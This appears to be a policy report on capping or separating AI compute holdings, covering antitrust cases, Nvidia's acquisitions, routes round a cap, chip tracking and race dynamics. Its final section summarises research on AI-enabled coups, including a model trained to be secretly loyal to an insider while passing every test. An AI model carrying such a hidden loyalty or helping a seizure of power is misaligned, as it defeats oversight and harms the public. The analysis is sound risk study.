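The loss of funding may be a bigger problem. Amazon and Nvidia promised $80 billion of the $110 billion in new investment that OpenAI announced in February 2026. A ban on suppliers' stakes would have ruled out that $80 billion. The cloud companies' investments have also helped to create the main challengers to Google's models, and Google has financed one of those challengers.

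The US Department of Justice found this argument persuasive. In November 2024, as part of the case over Google's search monopoly, it asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic told the court that losing Google as an investor would help OpenAI and Microsoft. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but the department dropped the demand in March 2025. It said new evidence showed a risk of "unintended consequences" and asked only for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

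A law could reduce this cost by letting suppliers keep small non-voting stakes or giving them several years to sell. Banks, pension funds and stock market investors could replace some of the suppliers' money. They would probably demand better terms than a supplier that profits from the developer's orders, so OpenAI and Anthropic would grow more slowly. Google can pay for its models out of advertising revenue, so it would not have that problem unless it had to sell them off.

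The boundaries between layers also keep moving. Google built TPUs for its own data centres and now supplies them to competing developers. SpaceX, which acquired a model developer, rents one of its largest data centres to Anthropic. OpenAI has been designing a chip with Broadcom. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the industry's basic structure is stable even though the technology changes quickly, and that waiting gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves. The four layers do remain recognisable, but a separation rule applies to companies, and the companies have moved between layers a good deal since 2024. A regulator would have to decide, for instance, whether a coding agent is part of a model or an application that runs on one. Judge Greene spent years ruling on similar questions after the AT&T breakup.

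### Why two judges left Google whole

American courts have recently considered breaking up Google, which works in every layer, though over its older businesses rather than AI. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, mainly by paying phone makers, browser companies and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine. These payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021. The Department of Justice asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and later its Android operating system if other measures failed.

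Mehta refused both requests in September 2025. Under earlier antitrust rulings, a court needs strong evidence that illegal conduct created or preserved a monopoly before it breaks a company up. Mehta did not think the government had met that standard, since Google owed part of its position to a better product. Google had imposed the illegal restrictions through its contracts, without using its ownership of Chrome or Android. He also thought selling Chrome would be messy and risky because it relied so heavily on the rest of Google.

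Competition from AI also made Mehta more cautious. He wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". At the trial on whether Google had broken the law, no witness described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. By the hearing on remedies in 2025, millions of people were using them to look things up. Mehta found that the chatbots' developers had the money and technology to compete with Google better than almost any search company had in decades. He let Google go on paying for default placement partly for this reason and partly because the companies it paid would suffer if the money stopped.

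Mehta instead banned exclusive contracts, and extended the ban to Google's Gemini app so that Google couldn't use the same tactics with AI. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how people use its results, and supply them with search results for a time. A technical committee helps enforce the six-year order. Mehta later limited Google's default contracts to one year. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

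Mehta's view of AI competition has held up fairly well, because people have continued to take questions to chatbots that they once put to a search engine. But the strongest challengers have also come to depend on Google for hardware. Anthropic rents Google's chips, and OpenAI plans to buy them. Mehta's order was not meant to solve this problem.

Google's advertising business is a closer parallel to the layers of AI. Google runs the software that websites use to offer advertising space, the exchange that auctions the space, and tools for the advertisers who bid. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for the first two and tied them together. The Department of Justice wanted her to make Google sell the exchange, and possibly the websites' software later.

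Brinkema also chose conduct rules over breaking Google up. During closing arguments in November 2025, she worried that a sale would take too long and be hard to enforce while Google appealed. Google had offered to let websites that used competing software receive live bids from its exchange. That would open up the exchange, but Google would still profit from favouring its own tools, so someone would have to keep checking that it doesn't.

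After these rulings, a court seems unlikely to separate chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers under existing antitrust law. Owning all three kinds of business is not illegal in itself, and Google avoided a breakup even after losing two monopoly cases. A general separation would almost certainly need a new law from Congress, as it did in banking.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Regulators can also prevent companies from combining layers by blocking mergers. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the best-known model hub, for $12.93 billion (Taha, 2026). More than 18 million people use the site, which hosts over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

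Hugging Face had been close to neutral among chipmakers. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek listed Nvidia among its investors alongside AMD, Intel, Qualcomm, Google and Amazon, all of which design chips that compete with Nvidia's in some way. They also warned that large companies had a reason to dominate the platforms where developers share open models, because doing so could attract talent and a loyal following and influence the direction of the field.

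Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open and that developers won't have to use Nvidia's chips. In *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, MLex expected this promise to become the central issue in the American and European reviews. Nvidia could keep to the wording of the promise and still gain an advantage by making sure that each popular new model ran well on its own chips on the day of its release and on AMD's a month later. It would also see which models and datasets were becoming popular, as Axios pointed out in *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026).

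The US Department of Justice is asking whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion deal for Hugging Face would let the chipmaker "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt competitors, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The concentration thresholds in the merger guidelines are of little help because Hugging Face doesn't sell chips, so the deal would not raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the chip market. The department would instead have to predict how Nvidia would behave as the owner of Hugging Face.

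These questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials are examining whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and the processors of Groq, another chip designer (鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*). Such an offer would resemble the tying that American law prohibits banks from doing. Officials are also examining a $20 billion deal in which Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives. Stan reports that the department wants to know whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review. Nvidia is also discussing whether to take over Reflection AI, which develops open models, or increase its investment in the company.

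Stanciuc (2026) reported in *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* that the French competition authority had almost finished a separate investigation of Nvidia by July. The European Commission does not appear to have opened a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face purchase. Ossowski (2026), in *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?*, expected Brussels and Paris to take a close interest, partly because the founders are French and half the staff work in Paris. But he argued that open models could make European governments and small companies less dependent on the largest American developers. That benefit could be real if Nvidia spends heavily on the site and keeps its promise.

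A law that barred chip designers from owning model hubs would block the purchase without requiring anyone to predict its effects, but it would do so even if Nvidia would have been a good owner. Neither of the main proposals clearly includes such a ban. Narechania and Sitaraman's proposed separation starts with cloud companies. AI Now's covers chip designers' investments in "AI development companies", a term that may or may not include a site that mostly hosts other people's models.

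### The Run:ai case

Nvidia's earlier purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up, raised the question of whether European regulators could review the purchase of such a small company. Run:ai's software distributes work across large groups of Nvidia chips so that fewer sit idle. The deal fell below Italy's merger thresholds and the EU's, which are based on revenue. Italian law lets the competition authority call in some smaller deals. The authority called in this one and then referred it to the European Commission, as Wilson Sonsini's *Summary of Key Developments* explains.

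The Commission approved the purchase without conditions in December 2024. The Open Markets Institute's *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition* described the deal as a way for Nvidia to reinforce its dominance and criticized the Commission for not investigating it in depth. Nvidia said it would make the software open source so that the software could support other companies' chips, and released the code for the main scheduling program in 2025.

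Although it had won approval, Nvidia sued to annul the Commission's decision to review the deal. It relies on a September 2024 judgment about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, according to the notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The EU's highest court ruled then that the Commission could not review a deal at the request of a country that had no power to review it under its own law. Italy did have such a power, but Nvidia objects that it is loosely defined and lets officials decide after the event which deals to examine, according to the law firm Weil. The EU's General Court heard the case in March 2026 (MLex's *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week* (2026)) and is expected to rule on December 16.

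A defeat for the Commission would make small purchases harder to review in one place. Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*, reported a warning that several national authorities might examine the same deal at different times. A defeat wouldn't make Nvidia give up Run:ai or affect the approval of other deals that meet the normal thresholds. Nvidia also has a fair complaint, since a company should be able to find out before signing a contract whether a regulator can review the deal.

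European policy may also be moving towards the critics of separation. The Commission's draft merger guidelines give more weight to the efficiencies that companies expect from a deal, according to lawyers quoted in Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*. Nvidia could argue that it will run Hugging Face more reliably and cheaply than an independent owner would. A separation rule would exclude that argument and apply equally to a start-up with no revenue and a $13 billion company. It would be more predictable than the call-in powers Nvidia is fighting, but depending on how broadly Congress or the EU wrote it, it could also have banned the purchase of Run:ai, which the Commission found harmless.

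## How could AI companies get round a cap, and could a regulator tell?

The Run:ai case concerns whether a regulator may review one small purchase. A cap on AI compute would face more than this kind of challenge, because companies legally avoided most of the limits described so far or persuaded officials to loosen them. The table lists each method and the form it would probably take in AI.

| Route | Earlier case | Likely form in AI |
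|---|---|---|
| Growth the rule does not count | Bank of America passed 10 percent of deposits by attracting customers | Buying chips under a cap that covers only mergers |
| Firms outside the definition | Countrywide took its deposits through a savings bank | Using small cloud companies that the cap leaves out |
| Affiliates and minority stakes | Berkshire Hathaway kept its votes in a utility just under 10 percent | Putting data centres into joint ventures |
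| Rented capacity | Technology companies lend through partner banks | Leasing chips under a cap on ownership |
| Foreign sites | The limit on liabilities ignores foreign banks' business abroad | Building abroad under a cap on chips in the United States |
| Emergency exceptions | JPMorgan bought First Republic | Seeking exemptions for military work or the rescue of a developer |
| Gradual reinterpretation | The Federal Reserve raised the section 20 limit from 5 to 25 percent | Persuading a regulator to narrow "control" or "use" |

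Renting would be the easiest way round a cap on ownership, because the rental market already exists. A company at the limit could sell a data centre to a smaller cloud company and lease it back the same day. Microsoft already gets some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI, and Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave. CoreWeave has 850 megawatts of working data centres, and there are dozens of smaller companies like it. If the cap covered only the hyperscalers, any of these companies could hold chips for them.

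Joint ownership is harder to judge because companies have ordinary reasons for it, such as spreading the cost. Outside investors own part of some xAI data centres and will own part of Hyperion, a very large one that Meta is building. If a cap counted only what a company owned outright, these arrangements would reduce its total, and a regulator could seldom prove that the company had chosen them for that reason.

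A law could deal with foreign sites by counting every chip held by a company that does business in the United States, wherever the chip is. But American inspectors could not enter a data centre in another country without permission.

AI companies have already approached Congress and federal regulators about an antitrust exemption that would let them slow AI development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A coordinated slowdown might reduce the danger from AI, and antitrust law makes one risky to arrange. But an exemption written in a hurry could let the largest companies agree on limits that suit them.

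One way to reinterpret a cap is to change how chips are converted into a common unit. Epoch AI counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, based on its top speed at 8-bit arithmetic. At that rate, a company with a million of them would hold about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, which would put it over a cap of 2 million. If the regulator accepted an argument that each chip did only 1.8 times as much useful work as an H100, the total would fall to 1.8 million, and the company would be under the cap without giving up any chips.

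### Hiring a start-up's staff and licensing its technology

A company can also absorb a start-up without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, maker of the chatbot Pi, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, much as if it had been sold. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June, hiring its founders and about two-thirds of its employees.

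In a letter to the antitrust agencies, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) listed Meta's deal with Scale AI, Google's with Windsurf and Nvidia's with Groq. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put the price of the Groq deal at $20 billion in a letter to Nvidia, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) put it at $17 billion. Groq still exists, but it lost its founder and senior engineers and has been trying to raise $650 million to rebuild. Nvidia also paid another start-up, Poolside, $6 billion for a licence and hired 109 of its staff, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

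American agencies often learn of these deals from the news. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act makes companies report large acquisitions in advance, but it applies only to purchases of voting shares, assets or stakes in unincorporated businesses. A non-exclusive licence combined with job offers doesn't clearly fit any of these, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). Goodwin found that US agencies had taken no enforcement action against such a deal by mid-2026.

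Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) got further with Microsoft's hiring from Inflection because the test in British law is whether a business activity has changed hands. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* found that a team with the relevant know-how may count as a business even without other assets. Microsoft had also gained access to Inflection's technology, so the team could continue its old plans at Microsoft.

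The CMA still had to show that the two companies together supplied at least 25 percent of chatbots in the UK. It did so by counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's, on the grounds that Microsoft could influence OpenAI. It cleared the deal in September 2024 because Pi had few users and competitors could easily copy its features. The CMA had therefore established that it could review a deal of this kind, but it did not have to decide whether to block one.

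The FTC and Department of Justice's joint *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) asked whether US reporting rules should cover these deals. The agencies had seen more unreported transactions with "the practical effect of eliminating a market participant". Some used convertible securities, which become voting shares later, so that regulators would see the deal only after the competitor had gone. Bank of America's convertible shares in Countrywide had similarly escaped the deposit cap.

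In *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*, Koenig (2026) reports a senior FTC official's argument that hiring-and-licensing deals already count as acquisitions of assets under antitrust law. If so, the agencies could challenge a harmful deal even if nobody had to report it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was less certain. MLex (2026) reported in June that the FTC was still studying whether its powers were sufficient.

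The Department of Justice's inquiry into Nvidia and Groq may provide an answer. It could lead to fines, but The Next Web thinks Nvidia is unlikely to have to undo the deal. Nvidia can point out that the licence is non-exclusive and that Groq's engineers were free to work wherever they liked.

A law could treat a deal as an acquisition if a company licensed a start-up's technology and hired more than half of its technical staff within a year. Amazon's deal with Adept would probably qualify. But the next buyer could hire 49 percent, just as some banks stay slightly below size thresholds. A start-up that had lost its founders and 49 percent of its engineers might be just as unable to compete. Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, warns that a broad definition could also catch many ordinary licences and hires.

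These deals would weaken a merger-only cap or a separation rule, because both depend on deciding what one company has acquired. The deals would matter less to a hard cap on compute, which would count a company's chips however it got them.

### What the public figures can show

American banks file detailed financial reports with their regulators every quarter, and the Federal Reserve used one of these reports to check that Wells Fargo was obeying its asset limit. Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI has to infer the number.

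Epoch AI first estimates the total number of chips sold, mainly from chipmakers' revenue and reported prices. Suppose a chipmaker earns $100 billion from AI chips. At an average price of $40,000, it has sold 2.5 million chips, but at $32,000 it has sold about 3.1 million, so an error in the price directly affects the estimated total.

Epoch then divides the chips among their owners. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one buys, so Epoch uses financial analysts' estimates. For example, analysts attributed about 9.5 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Meta in 2024. Data centres brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so Meta's share of data-centre revenue was about 11 percent.

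Epoch checks these estimates against the companies' reported spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending during an AI boom. Epoch thought this implausible and raised its estimate to about 13 percent. The check works less well for Google and Amazon, which also spend heavily on chips they design themselves.

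Epoch measures the uncertainty by running its model many times with different plausible inputs. It reports the median result and a range that leaves out the highest 5 percent and lowest 5 percent of results. If Epoch has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, it has also overestimated how many chips each Nvidia customer has. The customers' relative positions are therefore more certain than their individual totals, which makes the figures somewhat more useful for a share cap than for an absolute one.

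Epoch's estimates would still not be good enough to enforce either. Epoch assigns ownership without applying a legal test. It also generally counts chips when a chipmaker delivers them, but the buyer may be a firm that only assembles servers. A regulator that could demand invoices and delivery records would not need to estimate most of this.

### Registries, cloud reports and location checks

A chip registry would record the owner and location of every advanced AI chip and require an update whenever one changed hands. This looks manageable, because American states already register far more cars than there are AI chips in the world, and only a few companies sell the chips. The regulator could check buyers' reports against sellers'. But a registry would not show who was renting a chip, so a cap on use would also need reports from cloud companies.

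The United States briefly had a similar reporting duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location of any computing cluster in one data centre capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, and the existence of the cluster itself. That threshold equals about 50,000 H100s at their top 8-bit speed. The Commerce Department also proposed making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, but it had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

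Even in force, the order would not have required companies to report their total computing power, which a regulator needs to enforce a cap. A company could have held 1.2 million H100s in thirty data centres of 40,000 each without any cluster being large enough to report. Aguirre's proposal in Keep the Future Human is closer to bank reporting. Developers would send a regulator quarterly estimates of the computing power used to train and run each large model, and later back the figures with cryptographic proof from the chips. The proposal would still need a rule for adding up all the computing power a company holds.

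Location checks have come closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China, is one of three such bills that Congress has considered adding to its annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The defence bill's final text was due in December 2026. The version of the Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require security measures on exported chips, and would let it choose among location signals, on-site audits and other methods.

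In the signal method, a server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply makes the chip seem further away, and nobody can make it seem closer without copying the secret key that identifies it. An engineer quoted in TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* says the method is accurate enough to tell which country a chip is in.

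The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman and physicist who supports the act, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but other evidence supports him. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own TPUs in a similar way (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*), and the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says that prototypes already work on H100s.

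Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits instead of surprise ones, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors came. This is a fair criticism of a law against smuggling, but it matters less for a cap. A company near 10 percent of the world's compute would have millions of chips wired into buildings with enormous power supplies, and these would be hard to move before an audit.

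A bigger problem for a cap is that the act covers only exported chips, so it would miss those that American companies keep at home. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who controls it. An earlier draft postponed, until after further study, measures such as slowing chips down or monitoring their activity, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would come much closer to a registry, because an advanced chip could not connect without a valid operating licence.

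### One company under three definitions of control

Even with perfect records, a regulator would have to decide how much compute to attribute to a company. A company might own 9 percent of the world's AI compute, have long leases on another 6 percent, and own 30 percent of the voting shares in a second company that holds 5 percent.

| Definition of control | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the company owns directly or through a majority-owned company | 9 | 9% |
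| The same, but 25 percent of voting shares is enough for control | 9 + 5 | 14% |
| The same as the second, plus chips on long leases | 9 + 5 + 6 | 20% |

A 10 percent cap would not affect the company under the first definition but would make it give up half of its total under the third. The law could instead count a stake in proportion to its size, in which case the 30 percent stake would add 1.5 points and bring the total to 10.5 percent without the leases.

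The company could adjust to any of these definitions. Under the second, cutting its stake from 30 to 24 percent would lower its share from 14 to 9 percent. If the third counted only leases of a year or more, the company could sign eleven-month leases and renew them. The third definition also counts leased chips twice, once for the user and once for the owner. That is reasonable if both can exercise power through them, but companies' shares would then add up to more than 100 percent.

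Britain uses a more flexible test. The lowest of its three levels of control is "material influence" over a company's policy, and Weil notes that the AI cases let the CMA consider whether contracts can create such influence. For OpenAI, the CMA looked at Microsoft's role as a compute supplier, including its right of first refusal on new capacity. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA found that OpenAI's greater freedom to use other suppliers may have reduced the pressure Microsoft could apply through this role.

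A test like this is harder to game, but slow to apply. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) opened for comments in December 2023 and ended in March 2025. If the world's AI compute grew 3.3 times a year, it would more than quadruple in those fifteen months. A compute cap would probably work better with a fixed threshold, such as 25 percent of votes or any lease of more than three months, and a power for the regulator to add up holdings that companies had split to avoid it.

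### What a cap would need in American law

A cap on compute would need a new statute. Owning a large share of the world's chips is not in itself an antitrust offence, and the Supreme Court has said that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic importance, so an agency that tried to impose a cap under existing law would probably lose in court. A direct prohibition in the statute would also be harder for a later administration to abandon than the AI Diffusion Rule was.

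Congress would have to choose an agency and give it the power to demand records, inspect data centres and punish false reports. The Commerce Department knows the most about chips because it runs export controls, while the FTC and the Department of Justice know more about ownership and control. The agency would need engineers as well as lawyers, and enough staff to update the world total several times a year.

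The reporting rules alone could fail in court. In February 2026 a federal judge in Texas threw out a longer form that the FTC had introduced for merger filings, finding that the agency had exceeded its authority and had not justified the burden. Extra work for every company was hard to defend because most filings never lead to a serious investigation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Recent Developments in U.S. Merger Enforcement* (2026). The FTC had also failed to properly consider milder alternatives, such as asking for more information only in some cases. The FTC has appealed.

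A chip registry would face the same objection, since most owners of AI chips have far fewer than any likely cap would allow. Congress could require full reports only from companies with at least 1 percent of the world's compute, which would be at most 100 companies, and rely on sellers' records for the rest. Congress could also write the reporting duty into the statute, which would prevent most disputes about the agency's authority.

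If the agency chose the percentage, it would have to defend the number with evidence, which the FCC failed to do for its cable caps. Courts usually give Congress much more freedom to set economic limits, so the percentage belongs in the statute. A number with a reason behind it would still be easier to defend. For instance, a hard cap of 20 percent would require at least five companies to share the world's compute, provided the law counted each chip only once.

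Companies over the limit would also invoke the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The government would clearly have to pay for chips it confiscated. An order to sell them is different because the owner keeps the proceeds. In 1946 the Supreme Court rejected the utility holding companies' argument that forced divestiture violated the Fifth Amendment.

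A rushed sale would give a company a better case. When a regulation reduces the value of property without seizing it, courts generally weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably expect when it invested, and the nature of the government's action. Under a 10 percent hard cap at the end of 2025, Google would have had to give up 3 million H100-equivalents. If they were worth $20,000 each but sold for only $12,000 each in a forced sale, Google would lose $24 billion.

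A temporary limit on new purchases would carry less legal risk because the company would keep everything it had. The company could still object that it had already signed contracts for more chips, so Congress might have to exempt deliveries due within a few months or let the company resell the chips.

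## Would spreading AI capability across more companies reduce the danger?

A cap on AI compute could survive in court, and companies could fail to get round it, and it might still make AI more dangerous. The safety argument for caps has four premises:

- A company with a large lead in AI would gain dangerous power.
- The size of its lead depends on its inputs, mainly computing power.
- Caps would make those inputs more equal.
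- Companies of similar strength would then check one another.

The argument needs all four premises, and some have much better support than others.

### How a lead could become control of a country

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks could help a few people seize power.

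The head of an army or government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. *AI-enabled coups* notes that even dictators now rely on other people to stay in power, and those people can refuse. A general who orders troops to surround a parliament has to worry that some will go home, which would not be a concern with drones trained to obey the general.

Someone at an AI developer could also train a system to be secretly loyal to them while behaving normally in every test, and an army or ministry might then adopt it without knowing. Finally, a few people in a company or government might have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to build up power until they could stage a coup.

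*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes the forms a seizure of power might take. Plotters could turn an existing army against its government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their office.

Spreading capability across companies would help most against a private group with exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that developers share their best systems with several outside groups and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Spreading capability would help less against an elected leader, who already controls the state's forces.

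More companies would not prevent concentration inside each one, a problem Davidson and colleagues treat separately. If one person at each of ten companies could use its best model without leaving a record, ten people instead of one would have the opportunity for misuse. Companies of any size would need internal rules against misuse and audits of their models for secret loyalties.

Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, so the argument relies on reasoning about what future systems could do. It is still serious, because AI would only have to replace the people whose refusal could stop a coup. How large a lead a group would need is much less clear. Three months might be enough if AI were improving very quickly, but even two years might be too short otherwise.

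### Could a company pull ahead without more chips?

The best evidence on this question is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewing roughly 15 employees.

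The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI. It also found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration, a point Mowshowitz (2026) emphasised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

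The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers." If Anthropic is right, its methods contribute to its lead, and a compute cap would not restrict them.

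Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the compute used to train it and on the efficiency of the developer's methods. If each had contributed half of past progress, and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

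Finding better methods takes both researchers and chips to test their ideas. If the two matter equally and the developer has no extra chips for testing, finding them three times as fast takes nine times as much research work. Cotra's range is four to nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

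In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that a company whose researchers had become so productive would also give them more chips for experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. Tadepalli concludes that the finding favours rules restricting research compute.

Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, halving a developer's research compute would slow its software progress by only 27 percent. The developer could make up the difference with 76 percent more research labour, which better AI tools might provide without any hiring. So a developer with the best tools could keep pace with a competitor that had twice as many chips for experiments.

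This probably understates the effect of a cap on everything a company runs, because AI systems that do research need chips too. A developer at the limit would have to choose between running more of these systems and running more of their experiments. Computing power therefore still matters a great deal, but developers with equal amounts of it could progress at different rates. If two developers started level and one improved twice as fast, then after six months the slower one would need another six months to reach the point the faster one had already reached.

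But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with OpenAI or Google. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry. If every leading developer is accelerating, the gaps between them may not be growing.

### What a cap would leave unequal

A cap sets a maximum but no minimum, so developers can still have unequal amounts of compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, no developer used more than 10 percent of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. A cap at 10 percent of that total would have left OpenAI with almost three times as much as SpaceXAI. Making them equal would have required a cap of about 3 percent, which would have cut OpenAI's compute by nearly two-thirds. Even then, one might have had better researchers, data or methods than the other.

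A cap is therefore more useful for preventing an enormous gap than for closing an ordinary one. Without a cap, a developer could use a temporary lead in methods to acquire half of the world's chips, which would make the lead much harder to reverse.

### When competitors would check one another

Competitors can limit a company's power because its customers can switch to them, its employees can leave for them, and their AI can find and repair the software flaws that the company might exploit. These checks work better if the competitors' models are nearly as good as the company's.

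Whether spreading AI capability reduces the danger also depends on whether defence keeps up with attack. Suppose five companies each have AI that can disable a country's power grid, and none can repair the damage in time. Making the companies equal would then have given five groups the power to disable the grid. If their AI could instead protect the grid against any attacker of similar strength, only a company far ahead of the rest would be dangerous, and a share cap would make sense.

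The companies would also have to be independent of one another. Google owns part of Anthropic and rents it chips, so it profits from Anthropic's success and may be slow to act against it. Spreading capability across more companies could make it easier for a president to refuse one company's demands, but also easier to replace a company that refused an unlawful order.

### A model of a race

More developers could also make accidents more likely. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Its score is its skill minus its care, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

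The probability that the winning team's AI is safe equals the level of care that team took. A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If another team wins safely, a team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a competitor's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's skill, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. If the leader's level of care is *s*, the second team expects a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*) from accepting defeat. It could instead win by taking slightly less care than *s* − *d*, for a payoff of almost *s* − *d*, which is better whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The most care the leader can take without tempting the second team to overtake it is therefore *d*/*e*, or full care if *d* is at least as large as the enmity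 *e*.

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a care level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If a new team halves the lead to 0.15, the chance rises to 85 percent. The table applies the same formula to teams whose skill varies at random, with every level in the range equally likely.

| Enmity | Range of skill | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
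|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk because it usually narrows the gap between the best two. A compute cap could also raise the risk by narrowing the gap between existing teams. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger tends to increase as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A public registry of chips could therefore make a race more dangerous by showing each company how close its competitors are.

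The percentages depend on strong assumptions, so they are not forecasts. Those assumptions are that the first team to finish takes everything, extra care always slows a team down, nobody can check a competitor's precautions or make a binding agreement, and there is no regulator. The teams also choose their level of care only once, whereas real developers release many models and can react to accidents.

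A supporter of caps could reply that a company limited to a tenth of the world's chips would find it harder to turn an early finish into lasting control, so its competitors would have less to fear from losing. In the model, that resembles lower enmity. Halving enmity while going from two teams to five leaves the risk at about 67 percent, so with these numbers the lower enmity cancels out the effect of adding teams.

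Competition can also reward caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, other companies become more interested in adopting it. Amodei has an interest in this account. But a monopolist wouldn't face even this pressure, since its staff and customers would have no competitor to move to.

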